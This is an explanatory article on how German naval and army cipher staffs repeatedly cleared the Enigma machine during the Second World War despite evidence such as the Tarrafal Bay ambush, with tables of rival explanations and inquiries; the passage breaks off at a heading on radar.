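# How compromised organizations explain away evidence of espionage

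## What does it mean to explain away evidence of espionage?

Organizations that are being spied on often see signs of it and attribute them to something else. The best-documented case is Enigma, the cipher machine that the German armed forces used to protect their radio messages in the Second World War. Polish, British and American codebreakers read a large part of that traffic. In *Delusions of Intelligence*, the historian Ratcliff describes how German experts blamed the resulting leaks on every other possible source, even their own radio operators, and repeatedly investigated the machine and concluded that it was safe. Companies and government departments have since made similar judgments about hackers in their networks, and AI developers, whose trained models are worth stealing, face the same kind of decision.

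### The night at Tarrafal Bay

In September 1941 the German submarine U-68 was attacking convoys off West Africa and using up its torpedoes. Its commander radioed a request for the spare ones aboard U-111, which was on its way home. Early on 25 September he received a reply that only an officer could decipher. It ordered the boats to meet off Tarrafal, on Santo Antão in the Cape Verde Islands, a colony of neutral Portugal. According to his log, which the U-boat Archive has published in translation, the boats anchored 180 metres from the shore on the evening of 27 September, and the crews spent nearly four hours moving four torpedoes. A crowd gathered on the pier, including about thirty men who looked like soldiers, and a boat came out to the submarines twice. At 01.50, after both submarines had left, the commander heard an explosion so heavy that he judged it to be within 500 metres.

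He supposed at first that U-111 had found a target. Then he learned that a third boat, U-67, had collided with a strange submarine near the bay, and he wrote a fuller account. In this account, the coast guard expected an American attack and had called out a Portuguese destroyer and a Portuguese submarine "very similar to English CLYDE". The submarine had fired two torpedoes into the bay, where they exploded against the rocks, and had run into U-67 on its way out.

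It was in fact HMS Clyde. The Admiralty had sent it because British codebreakers had read the order for the meeting.

The commander had grounds for his account. He had seen the crowd, his watch officer had turned away a letter that was probably an ultimatum, and a guard ship would have had several hours to arrive. He concluded that coasts looked like a bad place to transfer torpedoes. That evening he asked by radio for supplies from the damaged U-67, and shortly before eleven another officer-only message gave him the meeting place. The two boats met off Mauritania on 2 October without trouble. The next afternoon he saw a periscope 500 metres away. Because the submarine did not fire from such a good position, he took it to be French, and he may have been right. The naval staff investigated the Tarrafal incident and concluded that the cipher had not been compromised.

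### What protected the message

Enigma looked like a typewriter. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard, which swapped letters in pairs, and then through three rotors, wired wheels that each replaced one letter with another. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors and the plugboard by a different path, and a lamp lit up under the enciphered letter. One rotor moved with every keystroke, so the substitution changed from one letter to the next. A printed sheet gave the daily key, the settings that everyone on a network used that day: which three of the navy's eight rotors to insert and in what order, how to set the rings around them, and which ten pairs of letters to connect on the plugboard.

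The order to meet at Tarrafal had an extra layer of encipherment, called Offizier. An officer first enciphered the text, using a plugboard arrangement and a starting position that the radio operators did not have, and then gave them the result to encipher again with the ordinary key. This kept the text from the boat's own radio crew, and a US Navy analysis, Crypto Cellar Research's *German Naval Ciphers* (1944), treats it as a precaution against betrayal. The extra layer was a weaker defence against codebreakers than it looked, because a month's sheet offered only 26 starting positions. Sooner or later two senders used the same one, which made the extra plugboard arrangement fairly simple to recover.

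German confidence rested above all on the number of possible settings. For the three-rotor naval machine of 1941 the sum runs as follows:

- rotor orders: 8 × 7 × 6 = 336
- rotor positions: 26³ = 17,576
- ways to connect ten pairs on the plugboard: about 1.5 × 10¹⁴

The product is about 9 × 10²⁰. US Navy analysts did the same calculation for the later four-rotor machine and got about 9 × 10²² (they called it 92 septillion, but the figure they printed is 92 sextillion). Other counts are far lower, depending on what they include, but the inference was always the same. In *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977), the German historian Rohwer gives the reasoning: trying so many combinations would take so long that any success would come too late to be useful.

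The Allies found Enigma settings without trying every one. They guessed a stretch of the original text, such as a weather report or a routine phrase, and ran electromechanical machines called bombes to find settings that fitted the guess. Reading enciphered messages by working out the key, instead of obtaining it, is called cryptanalysis. The Allies also used captured machines, key sheets and codebooks when they had them. A bombe's circuits could test all the plugboard pairings together, which removed the largest factor from the number of combinations to try. For a three-rotor machine, that left 336 × 17,576, or about 5.9 million combinations, which a fast machine could reasonably test.

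### Six explanations

An enemy at a secret meeting point is an anomaly, an event that is hard to explain if the organization's secrets are safe. It raises the worry of a compromise, in which an adversary has access to secrets that the owner believes are protected. But several kinds of compromise, or events involving no compromise, could have brought a submarine to Tarrafal.

| Explanation | At Tarrafal Bay | What would end it |
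|---|---|---|
| System break | Codebreakers work out the key from intercepted messages | Replacing the cipher or the flawed procedure |
| Physical compromise | The enemy has captured a valid key sheet | New keys |
| Mole (an insider working for the adversary) | Someone at headquarters passes on the meeting place | Finding and removing that person |
| Enemy sensors | Shore stations take bearings on the boats' radio signals, or radar finds them | Radio silence or new tactics |
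| Chance | A patrolling submarine happens upon the bay | Nothing to end |
| Benign fault or mix-up | The Portuguese guard reacts to intruders, or U-111 fires at a target of its own | Correcting the mistake, if there was one |

These explanations do not all fit equally well. Bearings on a radio signal locate a boat when it transmits, and U-68's commander logged no transmission of his own between the early hours of 23 September and the morning after the meeting. The other boats may have used their radios, but even a perfect fix on one of them would not have shown the British where it was going. But the order went out about three days ahead, and Patrick Beesly, a former deputy chief of the Admiralty's submarine plotting room, put the usual delay in reading German naval messages that autumn at 24 to 48 hours.

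Two explanations of the same evidence can also both be true. A German did sell cipher documents to French intelligence, and Ratcliff counts those documents among the aids Polish cryptanalysts used to build their own copies of the Enigma machine. If the Germans had hunted for a traitor, they could have caught the right man and still left Enigma messages as readable as before.

### Why new keys are not always a cure

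Of the distinctions in the table, the one between a physical compromise and a system break matters most in practice. A physical compromise is the capture, theft or betrayal of keys or equipment. If a boarding party seizes the key sheet for June, the enemy can read June's messages, but the sheet is useless from 1 July. A system break comes from a flaw in the cipher, software or procedure, and it lasts until the owner replaces whatever is flawed. Changing the keys only gives the codebreakers another day's work, and the owner can mistake the lull while they catch up for a fix.

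The German navy had prepared carefully for physical compromise. It printed the key sheets in soluble ink, and its general regulations for Enigma, a 38-page booklet that stayed unchanged from 1941 to the end of the war, had many rules about guarding material and destroying it when capture threatened. The US Navy analysts found no allowance for cryptanalysis in the booklet.

They also described what headquarters could do when officers feared that the current keys were compromised. It could bring the next period's keys into force early or, where that was impossible, have each boat calculate new keys from the old. In November 1943, for example, headquarters sent out a code name and a number, and the boats looked the number up in their navigational tables and took the digits 3, 6 and 8 from the result. They added 3 to each rotor number, starting again from 1 after 8, so that rotors 7, 1 and 4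 became 2, 4 and 7. They used the 6 to shift the rings and the 8 to move every plugboard connection eight letters along the alphabet, so that a cable between B and F now joined J and N. This was a sensible way to shut out someone who had only a stolen key sheet. But counting only the differences that mattered to a cryptanalyst, the procedure could turn an old key into just 8 × 26 = 208 new ones, and around the time of the Normandy landings American analysts broke one of these emergency keys in less than an hour.

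Much the same happened on a larger scale after May 1941, when the British captured U-110 with its Enigma machine and papers. Beesly recalled that the Germans assumed such a capture would let the enemy read their messages only until the captured instructions expired. The British kept reading the main operational cipher, with varying delays, until the end of the war.

The line between the two kinds of compromise is not perfectly sharp, because a compromise that starts with a capture can continue through cryptanalysis. The wiring inside the rotors was fixed, so anyone who captured a rotor still knew its wiring after the keys changed. Knowing the wiring did not by itself reveal the day's key, but it made a system break possible.

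### The pattern

People in an organization explain away evidence of espionage when they notice an anomaly, accept a rival explanation without a discriminating test, and keep using the system. A rival explanation is any explanation other than the one under test, which here is that the system is broken. A discriminating test is one whose result depends on which explanation is true.

After Tarrafal such a test was conceivable. The navy could have radioed an order, in the same cipher, for a meeting that no boat would attend, and posted an observer at a distance. If a British warship had appeared, chance would have been a very unlikely explanation, and neither radio bearings nor dockside gossip could have revealed the meeting place. If no warship had appeared, that would have proved much less, since the British might have read the order too late or suspected a trap. Even a warship's arrival could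 have been the work of a mole at headquarters. To tell whether a mole or a broken cipher was responsible, the staff would have needed a second false order, circulated at headquarters but never transmitted.

Kenneth Knowles, who tracked U-boats for the US Navy, described a later case in the papers by Beesly and colleagues. American forces attacked a refuelling meeting in a remote part of the South Atlantic and, as he remembered it, sank the tanker submarine and two other boats. The commander of a boat that escaped questioned the security of German communications, but nothing came of it because the high command was confident in its ciphers. Knowles admitted that the Americans had taken a risk. Their cover was a doubtful aircraft sighting and a partial radio fix.

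The Allies deliberately created rival explanations to hide their codebreaking. British rules, as Ratcliff explains, let commanders act on a decrypted message only if they could point to a second source, such as a prisoner's statement or a radio fix, and the decrypts themselves often circulated as reports from an invented agent called Boniface. A German officer who suspected direction finding or a spy might have had real evidence for it, planted by the Allies. So the plausibility of a rival explanation should have counted for rather little.

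An organization can keep a compromised system in use and still take precautions. In the winter of 1943 and the spring of 1944, after the Allies had broken up a series of refuelling meetings, the Germans blamed treason, direction finding and radar. According to the US Navy report at Crypto Cellar Research, headquarters told the commander of U-92 to form a special setting from private facts, including one letter of the first name of a lieutenant's mother and one digit of a seaman's street address. This was an ingenious way to hide a meeting place from a traitor ashore, but the Germans still sent the messages on Enigma.

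Two other failures resemble this pattern but call for different remedies. An organization may fail to notice the anomaly, perhaps because nobody reads the logs, and then it needs better detection. Or its leaders may know of a breach and conceal it from customers, superiors or the public, in which case they would learn nothing new from more tests. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the three apart because the system stays in use in each case, and they usually need internal records to settle which one occurred. For Enigma there is also the testimony of Heinz Bonatz, who had headed the German navy's radio intelligence service. Ratcliff reports that in 1970 he was still writing that the Allies could not have read German ciphers regularly. He offered their silence as proof, because he was sure they would have boasted. He had a reputation to protect, but he does not seem to have been hiding a breach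 he knew about.

In the modern cases, the anomaly is often an alert, an automatic or human warning that an intrusion may be under way. Security staff who close an alert as a false alarm are accepting a rival explanation, that there was no intrusion. They are very often correct, which is one reason the habit is hard to break. The usual measure of the damage is dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. Dwell time in a loose sense for the German naval Enigma would run from the spring of 1941 to 1974, when a British book, *The Ultra Secret*, convinced the Germans that the cipher had been broken.

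## What did the German inquiries into Enigma find?

German cipher staffs investigated Enigma's security on six main occasions between 1939 and 1945. The first inquiry started from decrypted German messages. Most of the later ones had to rely on less direct evidence, such as losses at sea, Allied estimates of U-boat positions and a warning from Washington.

### Polish decrypts, 1939–40

After the conquest of Poland in September 1939, German codebreakers found decrypts of prewar German messages among captured Polish papers. *Der Fall WICHER*, Joseph Meyer's internal study for the US National Security Agency, reconstructs the case from postwar interrogations that do not always agree. Mettig, an army signals officer, spoke of three messages from a German cruiser in Spanish waters in 1937, but he had joined the codebreakers later and was vague about details. Other papers showed that two mathematics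 students from Poznań had drawn remarkably high salaries. Captured Poles said they had broken Enigma, and the Germans also learned the project's cover name, Wicher, which means "gale".

The army and the cipher bureau of the armed forces high command both investigated, but they were on poor terms. An army captain named Kempe kept the documents and told Wilhelm Fenner, who ran codebreaking at the high command, only that they proved someone had broken Enigma. Fenner never saw them, and even after the war he would not state as fact that the Poles had succeeded. Two cryptanalysts went to question the prisoners but did not learn the method used to break Enigma.

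The German experts nevertheless looked for a weakness and found a real one. An operator chose three letters to tell the receiving station where to set the rotors for a message, enciphered them twice in succession and sent the six resulting letters at the start as an indicator. The repetition helped catch transmission errors, but it also meant a codebreaker knew that the first and fourth letters of every indicator stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. With enough messages from one day, these links formed patterns that depended on the rotor settings. Weierud and Zabell observe in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (2019) that the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had spotted the flaw within a few months, while the Germans missed it for nearly a decade.

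The experts calculated that an attacker would need either a special deciphering machine or a long run on Hollerith punch-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had made that effort. The Poles had built such a machine, the *bomba*. In 1940 the Germans tightened the indicator procedure and, by Meyer's account, raised the number of plugboard pairs from six to ten, which multiplied the possible plugboard arrangements by about 1,500, from 1.0 × 10¹¹ to 1.5 × 10¹⁴. The new procedure fixed the weakness that the inquiry had found, but the extra plugs gave much less protection against the British bombes.

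Early in 1941 the army's cipher office rechecked the calculations, corrected some minor points and upheld the conclusions. The office's war diary survives in part, and *Information on the Enigma cipher machine found in the War Diary* (2017) reproduces the Enigma entries. Over the following months the office's mathematicians found two partial solutions to the machine. They could recover the rotor settings from about 60 letters of enciphered text if they knew the plugboard connections, or the plugboard connections from about 200 letters if they knew the rotor settings. Each solution assumed that the attacker already had the other part of the key, so neither looked like a practical threat.

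German officers reopened the Wicher case in 1942, when they questioned Poles in Warsaw and Berlin, and in 1943 General Fellgiebel, the head of army signals, ordered another round of questioning. The most useful witnesses were two Polish officers in a prison camp at Hamburg, who said that their bureau had read part of the German army's Enigma traffic for several years before the war. They had headed sections in Warsaw but did not know how the mathematicians had done it. They remembered that a German change had stopped the reading, but they did not remember its date, so the Germans could not tell whether the cause was an earlier change to the plugboard or the new indicators of 1940.

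The German witnesses gave conflicting accounts of this interview. Otto Buggisch, an army mathematician, said the two Poles talked willingly but the interrogator, his colleague Pietsch, did not bother to get the details. Mettig said the Poles would not talk. Either way, the Germans concluded that someone had read Enigma years earlier and that there was no current danger. The prisoners had told them that the Polish codebreakers had moved on to France, which might have suggested that the work continued there. Meyer doubts that the navy ever heard about the decrypts, although naval representatives attended some interrogations.

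### The naval losses of 1941

The battleship *Bismarck* sank on 27 May 1941. Over the next few weeks, British warships caught most of the tankers and supply ships the German navy had stationed in the Atlantic to support her and other raiders. Admiral Kurt Fricke of the naval staff investigated whether captured papers, treason, radio bearings or codebreaking could explain the losses. He accepted his specialists' assurance that the enemy could not be reading the cipher.

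Chance did play a part in these losses. The Admiralty had planned to leave two of the ships alone, because it feared that sinking them all would reveal its source, but British warships came across both anyway. A German investigator who blamed some of the sinkings on bad luck would have been right about those two, but would have been mistaken about the larger pattern.

The affair at Tarrafal Bay in September alarmed Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats. He thought it unlikely that a British submarine had reached such an isolated place by accident, and he asked the naval staff to make the cipher safe. Admiral Erhard Maertens, the head of naval communications, handled the inquiry and reported in October. He also had to consider the case of U-570, which had surrendered to a British aircraft south of Iceland at the end of August.

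Maertens conceded that if the British had taken that boat's key lists intact and had also learned the secret keyword its officers had memorized, they could be reading current messages until new lists came into force. He did not believe this had happened, and he concluded that the cipher was secure. His worst case was a physical compromise, and he did not allow for the possibility that the British had broken the cipher system itself.

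The strongest measure of this period was the fourth rotor, which the Atlantic U-boats began to use in their Enigma machines in February 1942. For about ten months, British codebreakers could not read most of the U-boats' messages. The navy had been preparing the new model before Tarrafal, so the change did not result from the inquiry. But the blackout showed that changing the machine could protect messages in a way that new keys could not.

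### Allied position reports, early 1943

In the winter of 1942–43, the German navy's codebreakers, the B-Dienst, were reading the cipher that the Allies used for convoys. The decrypts included the Allies' regular estimates of U-boat positions. In January the B-Dienst also learned that British warships had orders to patrol the area where U-117 was to refuel other boats, according to *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a chapter of a wartime US Navy history.

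For each position reported in the estimates, Dönitz's staff asked whether the Allies could have learned it from a sighting, a radio bearing or radar. This was a good test in principle. In March 1943 Dönitz accepted that ordinary sources could account for all but two or three doubtful cases, and the staff took the result as near-proof of how well Allied airborne radar worked. Headquarters therefore repeatedly told U-boat crews at sea that radar explained their losses, gave them interim rules of conduct and promised countermeasures.

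The staff misread the result. Allied plotters would have filled their reports with bearings and sightings whether or not they were also reading Enigma, so the staff should have expected to find many explicable positions either way. The two or three positions that nobody could explain were the most useful evidence of whether the Allies were reading Enigma, but the staff set them aside.

The air force had doubts in the same months. When the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942, an intelligence officer took his suspicions to General Martini, the air force's chief signal officer. Martini lowered his confidence in Enigma from 100 to 80 per cent, a figure he does not seem to have based on anything. The air force kept using the machine, but Meyer credits Martini with a ban on sending operational orders by radio. The ban was an unusually useful response to a suspicion that nobody could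 prove, because it reduced what the enemy could learn whatever the source of the leak.

### A warning from Washington, August 1943

In the summer of 1943, aircraft began appearing at emergency U-boat meetings off Brazil. On 1 August, U-185 radioed where it would meet the damaged U-604, and Allied codebreakers read the message the same day. Three days later, the B-Dienst warned Dönitz of a report of a U-boat lying motionless on the surface in that area. The two boats and a third, U-172, finally met on 11 August, but another aircraft interrupted them.

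In the middle of this, on 10 August, the German military intelligence station in Switzerland passed on a message that the Americans had been deciphering the orders to U-boats at sea for several months and were reading all of them. The source was a Swiss-American with a high position in the US Navy Department. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy* (2014), which reproduces the German text, leaves open whether this person was a German agent or had confided in Swiss officials who passed the news on. Meyer writes that German intelligence considered the source its best in Washington.

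The warning was true. The English translation of the naval staff's war diary for that day gives a weaker version, a claim that the Americans could "pick up" submarine radio traffic. The diarist called this very improbable but noted that a careful check was again under way. The navy's cipher security section replied that continuous reading was out of the question. But it accepted that the enemy might have recovered cipher papers from a sunken U-boat, so it ordered a change of settings under the keyword "Andromeda".

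This was a *Stichwort* change, the navy's standard emergency measure, which altered the existing keys by a secret word. A British history of the work on naval Enigma gives an example. Every holder of the machine kept a sealed envelope marked PERSEUS. When headquarters sent out that name, the officers opened the envelope, found the word DANZIG inside and applied its letters to the printed daily key:

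- D is the fourth letter of the alphabet, so they added 4 to each rotor number, starting again from 1 after 8. Rotors 2, 7 and 5 became 6, 3 and 1.
- They added A, N and Z (1, 14 and 26) to the three ring settings, which turned BYL into CML.
- I is the ninth letter, so they moved every plugboard connection nine places along the alphabet. A cable between A and F now joined J and O.

The emergency key of November 1943 worked the same way, but with digits instead of a word, and was just as weak against cryptanalysis.

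As a precaution at sea, headquarters also told the commander of U-172 on 12 August to propose a new meeting place farther north, using the officer-only encipherment and disguised map squares. This delayed the Allies, who needed eight days to read his proposal. But U-185 then sailed for a refuelling point that the Allies had learned of three days ahead from another message, and they sank it there.

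The navy never fully resolved the August case. Its staff examined the recent meetings at sea and, according to Meyer, considered a break of Enigma only a tentative possibility. The navy later conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short period in 1943, but held that they could have done so only by obtaining the complete cipher material and the keyword through capture or betrayal. Captured sailors had similar suspicions. In September the former commander of U-199 hid a coded warning in a letter from his American prison camp. The warning was obscure, but he seems to have alleged betrayal in the radio service, because the enemy had known the content of a message about a meeting point.

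### Lost tankers, March 1944

The navy came closest to panic after losses in the southern Indian Ocean, where chance encounters with the enemy were implausible. The tanker *Charlotte Schliemann* was lost there in February 1944. The commander of U-532, who had been the last to see her, waited a month for a replacement, the *Brake*. On 12 March he watched the *Brake* sink before he had finished taking on supplies. He radioed headquarters: "Presumably provisionings have been systematically compromised."

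That same morning the B-Dienst had warned that someone was interfering with another meeting, 480 miles south of Cape Town, between U-178 and the cargo submarine UIT-22. By evening U-178 had surfaced at the meeting place and found a large oil slick.

Headquarters acted within two days. On 14 March it sent the refuelling submarine U-488 and three other boats a special setting called "Maske". The setting was built from the names of crew members, whom headquarters identified to each boat by service number. Headquarters cancelled the meeting place it had given the boats in an officer-only message on 10 March and assigned a new one under the special setting. It sent a similar setting, "Schatten", to boats in the Indian Ocean on 16 March. Over four weeks it issued eight such settings in all, until every U-boat at sea had one. It also used them to distribute a new keyword order, "Bellatrix alpha".

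Soon after the new settings came into use, the Allies sank two of the submarines, U-801 and U-1059, in the area of the "Maske" meeting. On 30 March headquarters asked U-843, which had refuelled there, to report its position and to say whether the enemy had observed it, and where. The B-Dienst had just decrypted an American estimate of a submarine's position in the South Atlantic, and headquarters wanted to know how the Americans had obtained it. The Americans had taken it from a decrypt of a message that U-843 had sent on 24 March.

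The commander replied on 8 April that the estimate had been very accurate and that he knew of no sighting by Allied forces, only of encounters with neutral Spaniards and Portuguese earlier in March. His reply left both codebreaking and direction finding as possible explanations, because a good bearing on the transmission of 24 March would have led to the same estimate. A boat that had kept radio silence after receiving an order would have been a much better test.

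The formal inquiry reached its verdict by late April. A message to German naval attachés on 25 April described an exhaustive investigation of the *Schliemann* and *Brake* sinkings. The investigators had studied the ships' own transmissions near the meeting places, the faint signals that a radio receiver gives off, and the known performance of Allied radar. They apparently concluded that the Allies could have found both ships by direction finding and analysis alone. That may have been possible, but the investigators do not seem to have asked how likely it was that two tankers would be sunk within a month in so remote an ocean.

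One later precaution gave the Allies serious trouble. From the middle of 1944 the navy equipped U-boats with individual ciphers, and it used them increasingly that winter. American analysts thought the *Brake* affair had prompted the navy to introduce them as a further safeguard against captured keys. The Allies broke two of these ciphers in April 1945, and only because someone had also sent the same messages in the regular cipher. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher* equates the effort of breaking each one with that of breaking a new month of ordinary Enigma traffic. Although the navy had misjudged the threat, it had divided its messages among so many keys that breaking any one of them yielded very little.

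### Frowein's proof and the last conferences, 1944–45

By 1944 several German offices no longer described Enigma as unbreakable and had begun to argue about how much machinery an attacker would need. Army mathematicians had worked on the question for years. In May 1943 they put the chance of an elementary solution, one that lines up many messages with overlapping settings, below 1 per cent as long as no single key carried more than 100,000 letters. They thought that sorting the messages with existing punch-card machines would take too much labour to be justified, but noted that this judgement might change if the enemy were assumed to have a substantial lead in deciphering machines. In July 1943 they discussed a method from the high command's cipher bureau for solving the plugboard machine and decided that it was possible in theory but hardly feasible in practice.

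A year later the army office examined the navy's procedures. Its diary entry for May 1944 records that the emergency key was completely inadequate, and that an attacker could probably solve the navy's regular general key through its link with the radio call signs. The staff also worked out a general method for solving the plugboard Enigma, which would need a large auxiliary deciphering machine.

The navy's specialists had reached a similar conclusion. The US Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946) includes a passage from a naval report of 10 July 1944, which calls a solution of the naval Enigma conceivable if the enemy had invested in extraordinary machinery. The specialists could imagine such a machine but were not planning one, because the question did not seem to justify so difficult a project. The Germans had received tips that the Allies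 considered such an effort worthwhile. An Allied prisoner in North Africa had spoken of a very large joint British and American "park" of Hollerith equipment, but nobody followed this up. Late in 1943, a German officer who had escaped in North Africa reported that the Americans had a big deciphering organization with such machines, but the Germans could not confirm it.

On 25 August the high command's cipher bureau compared the different models of Enigma. It judged that an enemy with considerable machinery could solve the army's version, but that the naval version, which it described as having four rotors with two notches each, would take too much effort. A notch is the point at which one rotor makes its neighbour move, and more notches make the machine harder to solve. But the machine the bureau judged secure was stronger than the one in the U-boats. The Army Security Agency's description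 of the naval machine lists eight main rotors, five with one notch and three with two, and an additional fourth rotor with none.

In July 1944 the German navy, worried by its U-boat losses, assigned Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein to study the security of its Enigma machine. He was given two officers and ten men, but the staff later shrank to two men of any ability. Frowein had worked on Russian ciphers and, by his own account, knew nothing about Enigma. By January 1945 he had shown that an attacker could solve the naval machine by guessing a short piece of the original text. Another prisoner told TICOM, the Anglo-American mission that questioned captured German codebreakers, that the analysis had taken only three or four months.

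Meyer says Frowein needed 50 letters of guessed text, while the Army Security Agency and Weierud and Zabell say 25. The
 lower figure is the better one because both sources for it cite I-38, the record of Frowein's own interrogation in July 1945. The difference matters because a routine heading or the opening of a weather report is at least 25 letters long.

Frowein's hand method started from the guess. The analyst assumed one plugboard connection, followed its consequences through the guessed text and dropped the assumption if it led to a contradiction. Frowein also suggested how to mechanize the work against the three-rotor army machine. An enemy could have punched a catalogue of 70,000 cards at the start of the war and used it as long as that machine stayed in service. Sorting the cards would take about 220 machine-hours, so ten sorting machines could test one guess in a day. This was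 slow compared with the bombes, but it required only office equipment.

Frowein thought the chief weakness was that the right-hand rotor moved its neighbour only once per revolution. For up to 26 letters at a time, everything behind that rotor stood still and acted as a single fixed substitution, which helps an attacker who has 25 letters of guessed text. A second notch on the rotor cuts that stretch to 13 letters. The navy changed this feature and awarded Frowein the War Merit Cross. The Army Security Agency considered the change almost worthless against the problem he had raised. It also found no sign that cryptographers in the army or the high command worried when they saw his results.

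The last round of discussions took place under General Willy Gimmler, who took charge of signals after Fellgiebel was executed for his part in the July 1944 plot against Hitler. Two of the high command's cryptanalysts told TICOM that Gimmler gave much the same lecture to every group, had no technical knowledge and would not listen to anyone. His instincts were better than they suggested. He put the security of Germany's own ciphers first and warned that codebreakers were now solving difficult machine systems without knowing the keys. He recommended sending top secret messages by courier or enciphered teleprinter, but the Allies were reading teleprinter messages too.

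At Gimmler's conferences, between November 1944 and January 1945, officers expressed concern that the military Enigma had not changed throughout the war. They approved a new rotor, the *Lückenfüllerwalze*, whose notches the user could rearrange so that an attacker would no longer know when the neighbouring rotors moved. The Army Security Agency believed that the rotor would probably have ended the daily solution of Enigma if the Germans had introduced it in 1943 as planned. Meyer dates the production tooling to February 1943. That May the army's planners postponed a decision until they had test results. In December the ordnance office reported that fitting a full set would require reconstruction, but that it could supply one such rotor per machine within a reasonable time. An order for 12,000 rotors eventually followed, and they were nearly finished when the war ended.

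| Inquiry | Trigger | Investigator | Main evidence | Verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–40, reopened 1942–44 | Captured Polish papers | Cipher staffs of the army and the high command | Decrypts of prewar messages; statements by Polish prisoners | The Poles had read some traffic, but there was no current danger | New indicator procedure; ten plugboard pairs |
| 1941 | Loss of supply ships; Tarrafal Bay | Kurt Fricke, then Maertens | Ship losses; the capture of U-570 | Cipher secure; captured keys could expose messages for a limited time | Reliance on the next change of keys; a fourth rotor, already in preparation, in 1942 |
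| Early 1943 | Decrypted Allied estimates of U-boat positions | Dönitz's staff | Comparison with sightings, bearings and radar | Ordinary sources explained all but two or three cases | Measures against radar |
| August 1943 | Report from the US Navy Department | Naval cipher security section | The source's statement; disturbed meetings at sea | Continuous reading out of the question; captured papers possible | "Andromeda" keyword change |
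| March–April 1944 | Loss of two tankers and UIT-22 | Naval high command | The ships' transmissions; Allied radar performance | Direction finding and analysis could explain the tanker losses | Eight special settings; new keyword order; later, individual ciphers |
| 1944–45 | Mounting U-boat losses; doubts about an unchanged machine | Frowein; Gimmler's conferences | Mathematical proof from 25 letters of guessed text | Naval Enigma solvable in theory | Change to the right-hand rotor; 12,000 new rotors, unfinished at the end of the war |

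## Why did the inquiries keep clearing the machine?

Weierud and Zabell found that some of Germany's best mathematicians worked on ciphers during the war, so a lack of talent does not explain the verdicts. The high command's cipher bureau employed Ernst Witt, who held a chair at Hamburg, and Wolfgang Franz, who broke a US State Department cipher and later became president of the German Mathematical Society. Weierud and Zabell blame the way the cipher organizations used their mathematicians. The navy employed relatively few.

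### The navy judged its own cipher

When the naval staff asked whether Enigma was safe, the question went to the people who ran it. Admiral Maertens, who cleared the machine in October 1941, headed naval communications. His division also contained the B-Dienst, the navy's codebreaking service, according to *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking office, OP-20-G. An officer there who declared Enigma broken would have been reporting a failure of his own service. The army's cipher office seems to have been the first outside the navy to examine the navy's procedures, in May 1944.

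Self-protection is an obvious motive but not a full explanation, because the division did admit other failures. In July 1943 its director wrote at length about the receivers that were supposed to warn U-boats of enemy radar. OP-20-G's *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence* relates that he admitted the U-boat had lost its invisibility, listed serious mistakes and announced a reorganization. The crews had already lost faith in the receivers by then, so he conceded little. Nothing comparable had forced the division to admit a failure of the cipher.

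### Experts who never saw the traffic

The German specialists knew Enigma's weak points well. After the war Otto Buggisch, the army mathematician, listed five of them for his interrogators:

- The fast rotor moved too regularly.
- The other two rotors moved too seldom.
- The machine held only three rotors at a time.
- The army issued only five rotors to choose from.
- The user could not rewire the reflector.

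The Army Security Agency thought that correcting any one of these faults could have kept the Allies from breaking the machine. But the German studies were theoretical, and the analysts never obtained real messages. Meyer explains that the armed services did not allow the codebreaking bureaus to monitor German traffic. The experts therefore judged Enigma as if operators followed the instructions, and did not learn how many messages began with the same stock phrases. The Poles, who had been reading German messages for most of two decades, knew far more about how Germans actually used the machine.

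This ignorance led them to judge the machine's safety by the volume of traffic, which was the wrong measure. Pietsch, who had questioned the Polish officers, put the safe limit at 20,000 letters a day. In December 1941 he discussed the army's fixed radio stations with two officers because the stations' traffic was approaching a critical level. Such a limit protects against an attacker who compares many messages in the same key, but it does little against one who guesses a short passage in a single message, the method the bombes relied on. The Army Security Agency found that German cryptographers had known by 1943 at the latest that a good guess could, in theory, break the army's Enigma, and that this hardly worried them.

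The Germans' own codebreaking successes may have reassured them. In the summer of 1943 the army's analysts broke Croatian messages enciphered on a commercial Enigma, which had no plugboard, with some help from key documents they already had. *Information on the Enigma cipher machine found in the War Diary* records that by July they could read almost all of that traffic. Dr Fricke, a mathematician at the high command's cipher bureau (not the admiral of the same name), told his interrogators that the plugboard was the real safeguard, which would have been easy to believe after solving the machine without one.

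The specialists also assumed that the enemy shared their limits. They dismissed attacks that needed large special machinery, which they had never built themselves. *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book, describes the German conviction that the best Allied cipher machines were unbreakable, which discouraged serious attempts to break them. The Germans captured several British Typex machines without their rotors at Dunkirk and made no progress. Meyer reports that after the war they excused this failure by saying that even Enigma was unreadable.

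### Evidence in separate hands

Germany entered the war with six main cipher organizations. Weierud and Zabell found little cooperation among them, except between the high command's bureau and its counterparts in the army and the Foreign Office. Even that cooperation was unreliable, as the Polish papers showed. Meyer's study contains at least four pieces of evidence that reached one organization but apparently not another that needed it.

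| Evidence | Who had it | Who apparently did not |
|---|---|---|
| Polish decrypts, 1939 | Army | The high command's cipher bureau, which heard only a summary; the navy |
| A claim that Austrian codebreakers had read some Enigma traffic before 1938 | Army | The high command's cipher bureau |
| French files showing that British experts had come to France to work on naval Enigma, 1940 | Navy | The high command's cipher bureau |
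| The report from the US Navy Department, August 1943 | Military intelligence; the navy | The high command's cipher bureau |

These items varied in strength. According to the French files, for example, neither the French nor the British had succeeded. Nobody seems to have had all four items, but anyone who did would still have known that four foreign services had attacked Enigma before or early in the war, that at least one had read it, and that a well-placed source said the Americans were now reading it.

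The reasons were partly personal, such as the bad feeling between Fenner and Kempe, and partly policy. A 1940 directive from Hitler restricted secrets to those who needed them, a practice called compartmentation. Meyer blames this policy for the cipher bureau not knowing about the 1943 report, and notes that it kept knowledge from the people who needed it. The bureau had belonged to military intelligence until 1938, so a few years earlier the report would have arrived in the bureau's own organization.

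Compartmentation served Germany's opponents much better. Meyer considers it the main reason the Germans did not believe captured Polish officers, who could only assert that the machine's cipher had been broken.

### Radar

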